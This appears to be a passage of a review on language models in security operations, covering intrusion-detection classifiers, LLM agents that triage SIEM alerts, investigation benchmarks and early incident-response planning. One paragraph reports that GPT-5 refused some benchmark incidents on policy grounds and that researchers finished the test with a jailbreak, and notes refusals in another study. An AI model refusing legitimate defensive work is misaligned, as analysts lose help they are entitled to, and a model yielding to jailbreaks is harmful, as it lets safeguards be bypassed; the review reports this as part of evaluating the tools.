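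Atif and Ali's experiment does not establish their conclusion that the misleading signal is spread across many features. Nearly all of the recovery came at the last step, which removed only three columns (the server's TCP flags and two window sizes). Removing those three alone might have worked as well, but they report no test of this.

They kept the 29-feature set because it scored best on CIC-IDS2018, which was meant to represent an unfamiliar network. The 0.812 is therefore the best of three results on that dataset, selected using its labels. A SOC has no labelled attacks from its own network, so it could not choose this way. If it chose by the score on the training data, it would take one of the first two sets, by a margin of less than 0.001, and miss nearly every attack.

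The choice of feature set may also account for some of XGBoost's 15-point lead over RoBERTa. Atif and Ali picked the set by XGBoost's results and then gave it to RoBERTa, without reporting how RoBERTa did on the other two sets.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because RoBERTa was trained only once per condition. XGBoost was trained four times, but the runs gave identical results on the second network, so they count as one. A random forest's scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.76 over four runs, a wider spread than the gap between RoBERTa and XGBoost. The classes were balanced, so precision would be far lower in deployment.

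The tie on the original networks is also uncertain because Atif and Ali split the flows at random. The 15,000 attack flows in the UNSW-NB15 test set have only 8,350 distinct combinations of the features that the altered-traffic test changes, so the training data probably contains many near copies of the test flows. Nobody can repeat the test with whole attack runs held out because the NetFlow versions lack the necessary time boundaries, which is why Campos rejected them.

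### Attack flows that look more normal

For the third test, Atif and Ali shifted the numerical features of each attack flow in the UNSW-NB15 test set part of the way towards the average normal flow, with limits that ruled out impossible values such as negative byte counts. They left the normal flows unchanged, so the false positive rates stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa. The strength of the shift is measured on a scale where 0 leaves the attacks unaltered and 1 would make them all identical. The recall figures below are calculated from the reported F1 scores and false positive rates.

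| Strength | XGBoost F1 | XGBoost recall | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 99.9% | 0.994 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 94.8% | 0.980 | 96.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.619 | 45.1% | 0.968 | 94.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.820 | 69.9% | 0.888 | 80.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 63.2% | 0.945 | 90.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.655 | 49.0% | 0.925 | 86.7% |

Atif and Ali take 0.5 as the representative strength, where RoBERTa leads by 17 points of F1. An attacker who could try several strengths would pick the one that works best against the model in use. That strength is 0.2 for XGBoost, where recall falls to 45%, and 0.4 for RoBERTa, where recall is still 81%.

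XGBoost's F1 falls, rises and falls again. This fits the way decision trees work, because a flow's classification can change when one of its values crosses a learned threshold. RoBERTa's steadier results have two possible explanations, neither of them tested. Atif and Ali suggest that RoBERTa processes the flow as text, with patterns that small numerical changes disturb less. It may instead rely on the six features that the alteration left unchanged, such as the protocol.

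The alteration is also the same for both models and doesn't exploit their weaknesses. Real attackers may be able to probe a classifier and adapt to it, which would make them more dangerous than this test. Atif and Ali call their figures an upper bound on robustness, but real attackers have to send traffic that still does its job, and some of the altered flows may be impossible to send, so robustness could be higher. The figures are better read as a comparison of the two models under one alteration. The paper also leaves out the standard defence of adding altered flows to the training data, which might bring XGBoost level with the other model.

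### Attacks that appear after training

In *A Systematic Comparison of Large Language Models Performance for Intrusion Detection*, Bui, Boffa and colleagues (2024) tested how the models' performance changes over time on data from real networks. They used 2.06 million events that a commercial firewall's rules had flagged between 26 May and 10 October 2023. The models sorted each event into one of five groups: successful attack, malware, failed attempt, false alarm, or other. The models read the contents of the packets, so they were not strictly flow classifiers.

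In mid-August the traffic changed abruptly and new kinds of event appeared. Bui and colleagues trained on everything up to 15 August, just before the change, and tested on everything later. They also ran a milder test, training up to 21 August, and a conventional random split. The classical competitor, which used word statistics, was the best of more than 50 combinations of model and settings. The table gives macro recall, labelled weighted accuracy in the paper.

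| Input | Model | Random split | Trained to 21 August | Trained to 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet contents and connection details | BERT | 88.2% | 91.7% | 72.8% |
| | Best classical model | 87.8% | 88.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus the firewall's name for the event | BERT | 97.8% | 98.2% | 79.1% |
| | Best classical model | 93.8% | 93.9% | 74.4% |

BERT scored 98% on a random split but 79% when trained without the August events, and the classical model's score fell by as much. The random split ranked the two models correctly but overstated how well they would work.

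Bui and colleagues attribute the drop to zero-day attacks, meaning attacks of a kind not seen before, but their description of the data suggests that false alarms also contributed. Most of the false alarms arrived between 15 and 19 August, so a model trained up to 15 August had few examples of them. Macro recall is the average recall over the five groups, so a model that fails entirely on one group can lose up to 20 points, and BERT lost 19. Confirming this explanation would require the recall for each group, but the main results give only the average.

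Six more days of training data seem to have restored BERT to 98%, but the later test skips the burst and covers only the following seven weeks. How quickly retraining would have helped during the burst is therefore unknown. The data also contains only events that matched a firewall rule, so the test cannot measure how well the model detects other attacks.

Ali, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models*, tried to detect new attack types directly. Their system, SiamXBERT, learns from 100 labelled flows per known class and marks a flow as unknown if it resembles none of them. They tested it on two IoT datasets, keeping nine attack categories out of training in each. It found 82% of the unknown attacks on CICIoT2023, with 26% precision, and 80% on IoT-23, with 48% precision. These were the best scores among the six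 systems compared, but SiamXBERT also marked 27% of known traffic on CICIoT2023 as unknown.

That 27% is mostly about known attacks, because only 18 of the 450 flows of known kinds in the CICIoT2023 test set are normal traffic. The test therefore barely measures how often SiamXBERT would raise alarms on an ordinary network.

Ali and colleagues also tested SiamXBERT across datasets. Its F1 for unknown attacks was 0.816 when it was trained on IoT-23 and the unknown attacks came from CICIoT2023, and 0.192 when the datasets were swapped. The normal traffic and known attacks came from the training dataset, so a model could score well by detecting that a flow came from a different laboratory. This may be why SiamXBERT did far better on CICIoT2023's attacks after training on IoT-23 than after training on CICIoT2023 itself (0.388).

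### Models that get instructions instead of training

A prompted model needs no training flows, so it should be less prone to learning the quirks of one laboratory's data. So far, though, such models have mostly been poor at basic classification. Bui and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a balanced sample of 100 firewall events, and its macro recall was 45%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

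In *From Flows to Words*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) prompted small models with one to seven billion parameters to classify flows from UNSW-NB15. Without guidance, the models often gave the same answer for every flow. Rehman and colleagues then added yes-or-no hints, such as whether a flow was unusually lopsided or fast, and for some runs tuned the threshold on a small sample.

| Test flows (balanced) | Model | F1 |
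|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 billion parameters, with hints | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3 billion parameters, with hints, examples and tuned threshold | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 7 billion parameters, with hints | 0.43 |
| 1,700 | Tuned threshold | 0.69 |

XGBoost had an F1 of 0.95 on the dataset's official test file. The runs used different models, prompts and flows, any of which could explain the decline. Rehman and colleagues interpret it as a sign that prompting works less well on more flows, but the models judged each flow separately, so the number of flows can't have affected the answers.

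In the last row, the model found all 849 attacks but also flagged 750 of the 851 normal flows, so the score does not show a recovery. Flagging every flow would have scored 0.67. The prompts also depend on the laboratory, because Rehman and colleagues set the hints partly from statistics of the dataset. One hint concerns unusual TTL values, the feature that Atif and Ali suspect identifies the sending machine.

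*Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2026) reports a similar comparison on traffic from a 5G test network. XGBoost made 65 errors on 243,174 flows, though on a random split. Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, had a macro recall of 0.67 on 300 of those flows. When the prompt included two worked examples, it labelled all 300 as attacks. The model took about ten seconds per flow on a laptop processor and 0.2 seconds through a hosted service.

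Mistral-7B is far behind current models, so its failure is weak evidence about them. Two studies with newer models had mixed results. Ali and colleagues tested IDS-Agent, in which a language model weighs the predictions of six classical classifiers. With GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, IDS-Agent's F1 for unknown attacks was 0.21 on CICIoT2023 and 0.07 on IoT-23. When the classifiers had more training data, switching from the much older GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna changed either score by at most about 0.02. A better language model can do little if the classifiers never saw an attack in training and label it normal with high confidence.

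In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) had newer models read the flows themselves. They compared GPT-5.6 Luna, a random forest and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed questions instead of writing text. Each received one or two labelled flows per traffic category. With one flow per category, Jev reached an F1 of 0.86 on 300 flows and found 84% of the attacks whose type did not appear among the examples. That was 1.5 times the recall of GPT-5.6 Luna, at about a quarter of the cost. The random forest raised 15 times as many false alarms as Jev.

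This is the best result here for a model without task training, but a random forest trained on a handful of flows is a weak baseline. The test data, NSL-KDD, is a cleaned version of a 1999 benchmark and has been online for so long that general models' training data may include it.

### When a language model adds something

For tables of numbers with plenty of labels, the gain from a language model is small or absent. Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection*, fine-tuned three small language models on CIC IoT 2023. By Atif and Ali's account, XGBoost had an F1 of about 0.97 and the best language model about 0.96. Ali and colleagues compared random forests with three BERT-type models at two sizes of training set:

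| Dataset | Labelled flows per class | Random forest F1 | Best BERT-type F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIoT2023 | 100 | 0.729 | 0.658 |
| CICIoT2023 | 100,000 | 0.801 | 0.822 |
| IoT-23 | 100 | 0.554 | 0.590 |
| IoT-23 | 20,000 | 0.621 | 0.651 |

The random forest outperformed the language models on CICIoT2023 when labels were scarce, so these figures do not support the common argument that language models need fewer labels. The BERT-type models led on IoT-23 with 100 flows per class, but each of the ten runs tested them on only about 60 flows.

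The case for language models is stronger when the input contains real text. In the firewall study, BERT beat the best classical model by five points on average, and the gap was widest when the input included the firewall's written name for the event. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and Mistral-7B did no better than BERT, although Mistral-7B has over 60 times as many parameters.

Pre-training can also help with unknown attacks. When Ali and colleagues replaced SiamXBERT's pre-trained weights with random ones, its F1 for unknown attacks fell by 0.11 on CICIoT2023 and 0.14 on IoT-23. But turning numbers into text did not always help. A transformer that read the numbers directly scored 0.13 lower than the pre-trained model on CICIoT2023 but 0.18 higher on IoT-23.

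Another reason to use a language model is that it can explain alerts. *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (Houssel and Layeghy, 2024) examined GPT-4 and Llama 3 as detectors mainly for this reason, despite the computation they require. But a language model can explain an alert raised by another classifier, which favors using one after a classifier that needs less computation.

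Rehman and colleagues propose such an arrangement, in which a fast tree model screens all traffic and passes doubtful flows to a language model. The benefit is speed, since Atif and Ali found that XGBoost ran about 5,800 times as fast as RoBERTa. But the arrangement loses much of RoBERTa's advantage on altered traffic. If XGBoost passes on only what it flags, and it flags 45% of the altered attacks, RoBERTa can find no more than 45% of them.

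To benefit from RoBERTa's steady performance, a SOC would have to run it on every flow. At roughly a hundred flows a second, it could process over eight million a day, enough for a small network except during traffic peaks and floods. At the 0.81% false positive rate measured on the network it trained on, it would raise about 8,100 false alarms per million normal flows.

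## How LLM agents investigate alerts, and which attacks they dismiss

Language models are better suited to investigating alerts than to classifying network flows, because a SOC with a few thousand alerts a day can spend ten seconds and ten cents on each. Unlike a classifier, an LLM agent can also collect more evidence before it decides, so its verdicts depend on where it searches and what it concludes when a search finds nothing.

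### One investigation, search by search

Suppose a web server answers a request for the folder /backup_2019/ with an error, and a detection rule raises an alert. This example is invented, but the alert type and search tools come from ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark Tsegai and colleagues built from recorded activity. The request may come from a visitor with an old bookmark, or from a program that tries thousands of common folder names to see which exist. Attackers use this technique, called directory enumeration, to look for a way in.

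The agent receives the alert, with its time, machine, rule number and source address. It then picks a search, reads the result and decides whether to search again:

1. It searches the SIEM for other records that mention /backup_2019/. The program asked for each folder only once, so the search finds nothing beyond the alert itself.
2. It widens the time window from ten minutes to a day and again finds nothing.
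3. It searches for the source address instead and finds 900 failed requests within two minutes, each for a different folder.

The agent escalates the alert after step 3. An agent that stops after step 2 has seen one failed request and no related activity, so it may well dismiss the alert. Tsegai and colleagues describe a real miss of this kind, in which the agent searched for a web path that occurs only once in a scan, found only the original alert, and closed it.

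### Five agent designs and the attacks they missed

To build ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and let its rules raise the alerts. Annotations in the recordings, hidden from the agents, show which alerts belong to attacks. The sample contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to attacks. Of these, 126 come from directory enumeration, 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, and three from a scan for running services. The other two come from privilege escalation, in which an intruder with an ordinary account gains administrator rights.

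Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, each with GPT-4.1 (an OpenAI model from April 2025) and the same search tools. Some counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and totals.

| Design | Procedure | Attacks missed (of 225) | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then one verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 0.744 |
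| ReAct | Up to five searches, with reasoning after each result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct runs and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then criticism and revision of the verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions that the model answers before it revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 0.371 |

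Escalating every alert would give an F1 of 0.31, so Chain-of-Verification barely improved on having no triage. It also used the most tokens of any design, 33,438 per alert. Direct-Prompt used 5,075 and had the best F1.

In the transcripts, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. The agents apparently took an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, although it means only that one search found nothing.

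Across all five designs, the agents dismissed 937 benign alerts and 211 attack alerts after investigations that retrieved no records. Attacks made up 18% of these dismissals, the same share as in the whole sample, so the dismissals were no more accurate than closing alerts at random. Escalating all of these alerts would have caught the 211 attacks but added 937 false escalations, more than four for each attack.

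Continued searching did not solve the problem by itself. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two searches returned nothing. This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise anyway. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated nearly the same share of the attacks for which they had found records (72% and 70%). ReAct did worse overall mainly because it more often found no records.

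Asking the model to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false escalations from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification missed 54 of the 121 attacks it had initially caught. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record, so the model was reinterpreting the same evidence.

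ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Three of the other designs had the same imbalance, and Direct-Prompt showed no difference. A dismissal should rest on at least as much evidence as an escalation, because a dismissed alert may never get a second look.

Most of the missed attacks could have been caught with the tools, because only 26 of the 225 attacks were missed by all five designs. A SOC that ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them escalated would have caught 199 attacks (88%), but would also have made 143 false escalations.

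### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design their own system, AIDA. It divides the work among three roles played by a language model and one ordinary program:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five per round.
2. The Executor, which contains no language model, runs each search. It writes the result to a ledger that later steps can add to but not change, and it records whether the search returned records, found nothing or failed.
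3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it. Once it has used its five searches, it has to commit.
4. The Adversary receives the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for something specific that is missing and could change it.
5. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or names the evidence to collect in another round, up to a limit of three rounds.

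The Judge escalates an alert only if there are concrete signs of an attack. It dismisses one only if the evidence supports a benign explanation or the search was thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

One of the published investigations began with a successful login to a mail account from an internal address. The Strategist found seven such logins within three minutes, attributed them to a script, and proposed escalating the alert with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed and dismissed the alert, which was benign.

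On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1%) and escalated 12 benign alerts, for an F1 of 0.958. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it had at least one record before reaching a verdict on every attack alert. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, roughly seven times as much as Direct-Prompt.

### Which part of AIDA made the difference

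In AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), the Judge's review reduced false escalations but not missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time dismissing a benign alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. This cut false escalations from 43 to 12. The Strategist's verdicts alone had an F1 of about 0.90. The Judge never escalated an attack that the Strategist had dismissed, so both missed the same seven attacks. It could have asked for more evidence, but every investigation with GPT-4.1 ended in the first round.

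Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks. The counts below are calculated from their rates.

| Roles in use | Attacks missed (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
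| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The full system made four fewer false escalations than the Strategist alone but used more than five times as many tokens. The difference in F1 could be due to chance. The only statistically significant result in this test is that the full system does better than the version in which the Adversary makes the final decision.

So nearly all of the gain comes from the Strategist, which missed about 7% of the attacks in this subset when it worked alone. It differs from the earlier designs in its labelled search results and its instructions. The prompt warns that a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation, that finding no related events does not make an alert benign, and that for scans, the contents of the alert itself are often the only sign of an attack. Tsegai and colleagues did not give these instructions to Direct-Prompt or ReAct, so a few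 sentences of advice, which a SOC could easily add to its own prompts, may account for most of the improvement.

The last piece of advice also fits this benchmark closely, since 223 of its 225 attack alerts come from scans.

### A simple rule with a better score

The paper also lists which detection rules raised the alerts:

| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error | 187 | 0 |
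| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Start of an encrypted connection (TLS handshake) | 3 | 273 |
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| Generic intrusion detection event | 0 | 275 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

A simple filter that escalates every alert from the two web-server rules and dismisses all others would catch 220 of the 225 attacks with no false escalations. Its F1 would be 0.989, higher than AIDA's 0.958.

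The comparison is unfair to AIDA in one respect, because the filter comes from someone who has seen the answers. The filter would also fail on most public websites, where broken links and search-engine crawlers cause errors all day. Triage of such alerts requires distinguishing a scan from a harmless error, such as one caused by an old bookmark. The benchmark cannot measure this ability because its sample contains no benign web errors, so an agent could score very well by treating every web error as an attack.

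The filter misses five attack alerts, which must be the three from the service scan and the two from privilege escalation. AIDA and Direct-Prompt each caught one of these five. Three attack alerts in the sample also have log lines that differ from benign ones only in the time and process number, and AIDA missed all three. The 3.1% is therefore essentially a result about web scans. A SOC would care more about the privilege escalation, because that intruder is already inside. AIDA caught one of those two alerts, but two are too few to estimate how often it would catch such attacks.

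Tsegai and colleagues also derived AIDA from failures on the same alerts they later used to test it. They tuned its prompts on 170 other alerts, but these came from the same four days and the same attack. The leakage is probably modest, because a prompt can't memorise a recording the way a trained classifier can, but a fair test still needs a different attack.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second recording, which covers five days of a different attack that includes password cracking, remote commands and data theft. Of its 337 alerts, 20 (5.9%) belong to the attack. With the same prompts and settings, AIDA reached an F1 of 0.927, catching 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalating 2 of the 317 benign ones. This is the best evidence that AIDA's results hold beyond the first recording, though with 20 attack alerts the 95% interval for recall runs from about 76% to 99%. Tsegai and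 colleagues do not report how Direct-Prompt or a simple filter performed on these alerts. Both recordings also come from the same family of eight, and AIDA has not been tested on the other six.

### What happens when the evidence comes with the alert

If failed searches cause most of the misses, an agent that gets its evidence along with the alert should miss fewer attacks. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) include a test with this setup in SIABench, the benchmark presented in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. For each of 135 alerts, the agent receives a recording of about 10,000 network packets, which it can examine with standard tools, and must classify the alert as a true or false positive.

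GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of the 100 alerts from one public dataset and 97.1% of the 35 from another, CIC-IDS2017. Over both sets it missed 3 of 55 attacks and wrongly escalated none of the 80 benign alerts. The 97.1% is less impressive than it looks because the second set contains only five attacks, and GPT-5 missed one. The set's labels also come from the original CIC-IDS2017, which has known labelling errors. Unlike the data in a SIEM, the recordings supplied with many of the benign alerts contain only benign traffic, so an agent can often classify an alert correctly by checking whether anything in its recording looks like an attack.

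Giving a model the evidence can also cause the opposite error, a false alarm. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on detailed logs of what programs did on a Linux or Windows machine, in 51 attack and benign scenarios. The models were good at spotting data theft, but in the other tasks, which included triage, they often reported harmless activity as attacks. Unusual file or process names and bursts of activity triggered these false alarms. A log of several thousand lines nearly always contains something unusual, whereas an agent that searches sees only the records it retrieves. When the models identified a real attack, their explanations were mostly accurate.

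### Credit for evidence beyond the alert

An agent can also reach the right verdict without investigating anything, for example by learning that a certain kind of alert is usually real. Researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed *SIR-Bench* to detect this. They replayed variations of 129 patterns from past security incidents in dedicated cloud accounts, producing 794 cases (475 attacks and 319 false alarms). Security engineers listed the facts that a good investigation of each case should uncover. A finding counts as new only if the alert did not contain it, the agent had to use a tool to discover it, and it is independent evidence for or against an attack. A program then measures how much the wording of the agent's report overlaps with the engineers' list, and its results agreed with human markers 91.3% of the time.

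The researchers tested only their own agent. On average over ten runs, it missed 14 of the 475 attacks (2.9%) and wrongly escalated 85 of the 319 false alarms (27%). Although its verdicts were usually right, it uncovered only 41.9% of the new findings on the engineers' list in the attack cases.

Some of these averages cannot be right. The agent uncovered 41.9% of the findings in cases of unauthorised access, its best category, and between 18% and 36% in the other three, so the overall figure must be below 41.9%. Weighting the categories by number of attacks gives about 34%. The same check on false alarms gives 100 wrong escalations instead of the reported 85. The figure for missed attacks is consistent with the category results.

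The agent's only log source was CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS services but not activity inside a machine. In the category where malicious files run on a machine, the agent uncovered just 18% of the findings but escalated 96% of the attacks, along with more than half of the false alarms. This agent tended to escalate when evidence was missing, unlike the five designs in ALERT-BENCH, which tended to dismiss.

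That choice matters a lot when attacks are rare. The last column below shows the precision calculated for each result, assuming that one alert in 1,000 is a real attack.

| Test and agent | Attacks missed | Benign alerts escalated | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) | 38% |
| ALERT-BENCH, AIDA | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1.2%) | 8% |
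| ALERT-BENCH, AIDA on the second recording | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 317 (0.6%) | 13% |
| SIABench, GPT-5 | 3 of 55 (5%) | 0 of 80 | at least 2.5% |
| SIABench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 55 (2%) | 7 of 80 (9%) | 1% |
| *SIR-Bench*, AWS's agent | 14 of 475 (3%) | 85 of 319 (27%) | 0.4% |

GPT-5 made no errors on the 80 benign alerts, but that result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3.7%, so its entry is a lower limit.

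A precision of 8% may be quite workable. SOCs in the survey that TechSpective described received an average of 4,330 alerts a day. At that volume, AIDA would escalate about 55 alerts, 4 of them real, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take under five hours. AWS's agent would also catch about four attacks but escalate some 1,150 alerts, which would take twelve analysts all day. Part of this gap arises because the AWS researchers built their false alarms to look suspicious, while most benign alerts in ALERT-BENCH are routine events such as mail logins. Neither escalation rate can be expected to hold on another network, and AIDA's is likely to rise on a public web server.

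### Reconstructing an attack

After escalation, someone has to find out how the attackers got in and what they did. SIABench tests this on 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which address scanned the network or which file the attackers ran. To answer them, the agent examines network recordings, copies of a machine's memory and suspicious files.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident correctly, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every question right in 5. Many errors led to errors on later questions. If an agent fails to extract a malicious file from a recording, it cannot answer questions about that file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about reconnaissance correctly and GPT-5 answered 90%, but both scored only 74% on the techniques that attackers use to hide.

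Jajodia and colleagues took the incidents, which have public solutions, from training websites. They reworded the scenarios and replaced the names so that models could not simply recall the answers. As a check, they also tried newer exercises. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions from exercises that appeared after its training data ended, about the same rate as on the earlier ones. This is reassuring, although 20 questions is a small sample.

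*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests the same skill by having agents search a database. Microsoft researchers on the team simulated eight attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud and stored the resulting logs in 57 tables. Each question starts from one alert and asks for a detail of another, such as the account an attacker used next, so the agent has to follow the links between them. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that contains an intermediate step earns at most 0.4 points for the step just before the end, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on.

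Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score on the 589 test questions, 0.606. Because answers can earn partial credit, the model answered at most 61% of the questions correctly. All the questions concern real attacks, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent would raise a false alarm or close an alert too early.

Scores are lower still on *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, partly because of strict marking. *CyberSOCEval* gives models a report on what malware did when it ran in an isolated test machine, followed by multiple-choice questions with up to ten correct options. Models get credit only for selecting every correct option and no others. They answered 23% to 34% of these questions correctly, and 43% to 53% of a second set about threat reports supplied as images. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 89% of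 the time would still answer only about 30% of the questions correctly, so these scores are compatible with a fair understanding of the reports. The models did no searching, so the results reflect reading comprehension more than investigation.

The lowest scores come from a test without any alert. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave agents a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the malicious events. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the events on average. An attack can produce many malicious events, and an agent that finds a few of them has in effect found the attack, so this score does not mean that the model missed 96% of the attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 found at least half of the events for 5 of the 13 attack stages, while the other four models did not do so for any stage. The result suggests that agents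 depend heavily on detection rules to give them a starting point.

### How far the results depend on the model

The main ALERT-BENCH results are for GPT-4.1, which newer models have overtaken at investigation. Scores on the two benchmarks that test many models rose fast between 2024 and late 2025. The ExCyTIn-Bench figure for GPT-5 comes from SC Media, and the others come from Wu and colleagues.

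| Model | ExCyTIn-Bench (average points) | SIABench (average share of questions answered) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.293 | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 | |
| o3 | 0.456 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 0.562 | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.582 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 | |

Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-4.1. The 40% of attacks that Direct-Prompt missed may therefore be a poor guide to what the same design would miss with a current model, and nobody seems to have published that test. ExCyTIn-Bench and SIABench also lack scores for models from late 2026.

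However, a newer or larger model doesn't guarantee better triage. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five open-weight models on the subset of 300 alerts. Qwen3.5 9B, one of the smallest, made exactly as many errors of each kind as GPT-4.1. GPT-OSS 120B, with 13 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5 9B, had an F1 of 0.717. Gemma4 31B missed no attacks but escalated 13% of the benign alerts, a trade-off some SOCs might prefer. Anand and colleagues also found that smaller models sometimes matched or beat larger ones, and that the same prompt change could help one model and harm another.

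Giving a model more time to reason has mixed effects. SC Media reports that GPT-5 scored 0.562 on ExCyTIn-Bench at its high reasoning setting and 0.375 at its low one. In *Choose your fighter*, Bianco (2026) describes a test in which the security company Cisco Talos compared 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models judged whether 80,054 log records were real or artificial. More reasoning often raised the cost without improving the score, and sometimes the score fell.

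Bianco's test has a serious gap because its only dataset was artificial. A model that calls everything artificial would get a perfect score, so the results can't show whether a model can tell artificial data from real data. The finding about consistency is more useful. Some combinations had a good median score over five rounds but occasionally scored poorly. For a SOC, this inconsistency matters more than the average score, because an agent usually investigates an alert once. Tsegai and colleagues ran each design only once per alert, so their figures don't show how often a second run would have reached a different verdict.

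Models may also refuse to investigate an alert. GPT-5 rejected some of the SIABench incidents as violations of its usage policy, and Jajodia and colleagues completed the test with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. GPT-5's 81% score therefore depends on a workaround that few SOCs would want to rely on. Bianco also repeated some runs because of refusals. Logs of an attack are full of malicious commands, so an agent is most likely to refuse when the alert is real.

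## How language models plan the response to an incident

Unlike a triage verdict, which is either right or wrong, a response plan has no single correct version. Suppose ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key, is running on one server. A responder could unplug the server, block the attackers' address at the firewall or suspend the machine, and any of these may be a good first move. Each action changes the system, so the value of a step depends on the steps before it. Wiping the server makes sense after someone has copied its disk, but wiping it earlier destroys the evidence.

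A wrong action also does damage. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but isolating a healthy database server cuts off everyone who depends on it until someone notices the mistake. A good score for response plans would reflect this damage as well as progress against the attack.

### FalconLLM and other early advice

The first version of the SecurityBERT paper, from June 2023, used FalconLLM for incident response and recovery. Its abstract gives an accuracy figure for detection but none for the responses. Ferrag and colleagues dropped FalconLLM from the abstract when they revised the paper in February 2024. Neither abstract indicates that the team measured whether FalconLLM's advice would have stopped an attack.

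*LLM-based Multi-class Attack Analysis and Mitigation Framework in IoT/IIoT Networks* (2025), which uses the same dataset as SecurityBERT, describes evaluations of AI-written mitigation advice as still purely qualitative, with no standard benchmark.

Tiparadi, Krishnan and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on that dataset to label traffic and write a mitigation at the same time (*Automated IoT Threat Monitoring & Mitigation using Tiny LLMs*). The models separated attacks from normal traffic with 100% accuracy, which the dataset's misspelt zeros could explain. The best model chose the right label out of fifteen 76.93% of the time. Its errors were all on attack rows, since it never confused attacks with normal traffic. If the advice follows the label, at least 23% of the attack rows would get advice for the wrong attack.

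### Six conditions for recovery

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, went much further towards measuring response. They describe progress after an attack with a recovery state, a list of six yes-or-no values that follow the usual stages of incident response:

| Component | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| Containment | the attack can no longer spread |
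| Assessment | responders know its scope and severity |
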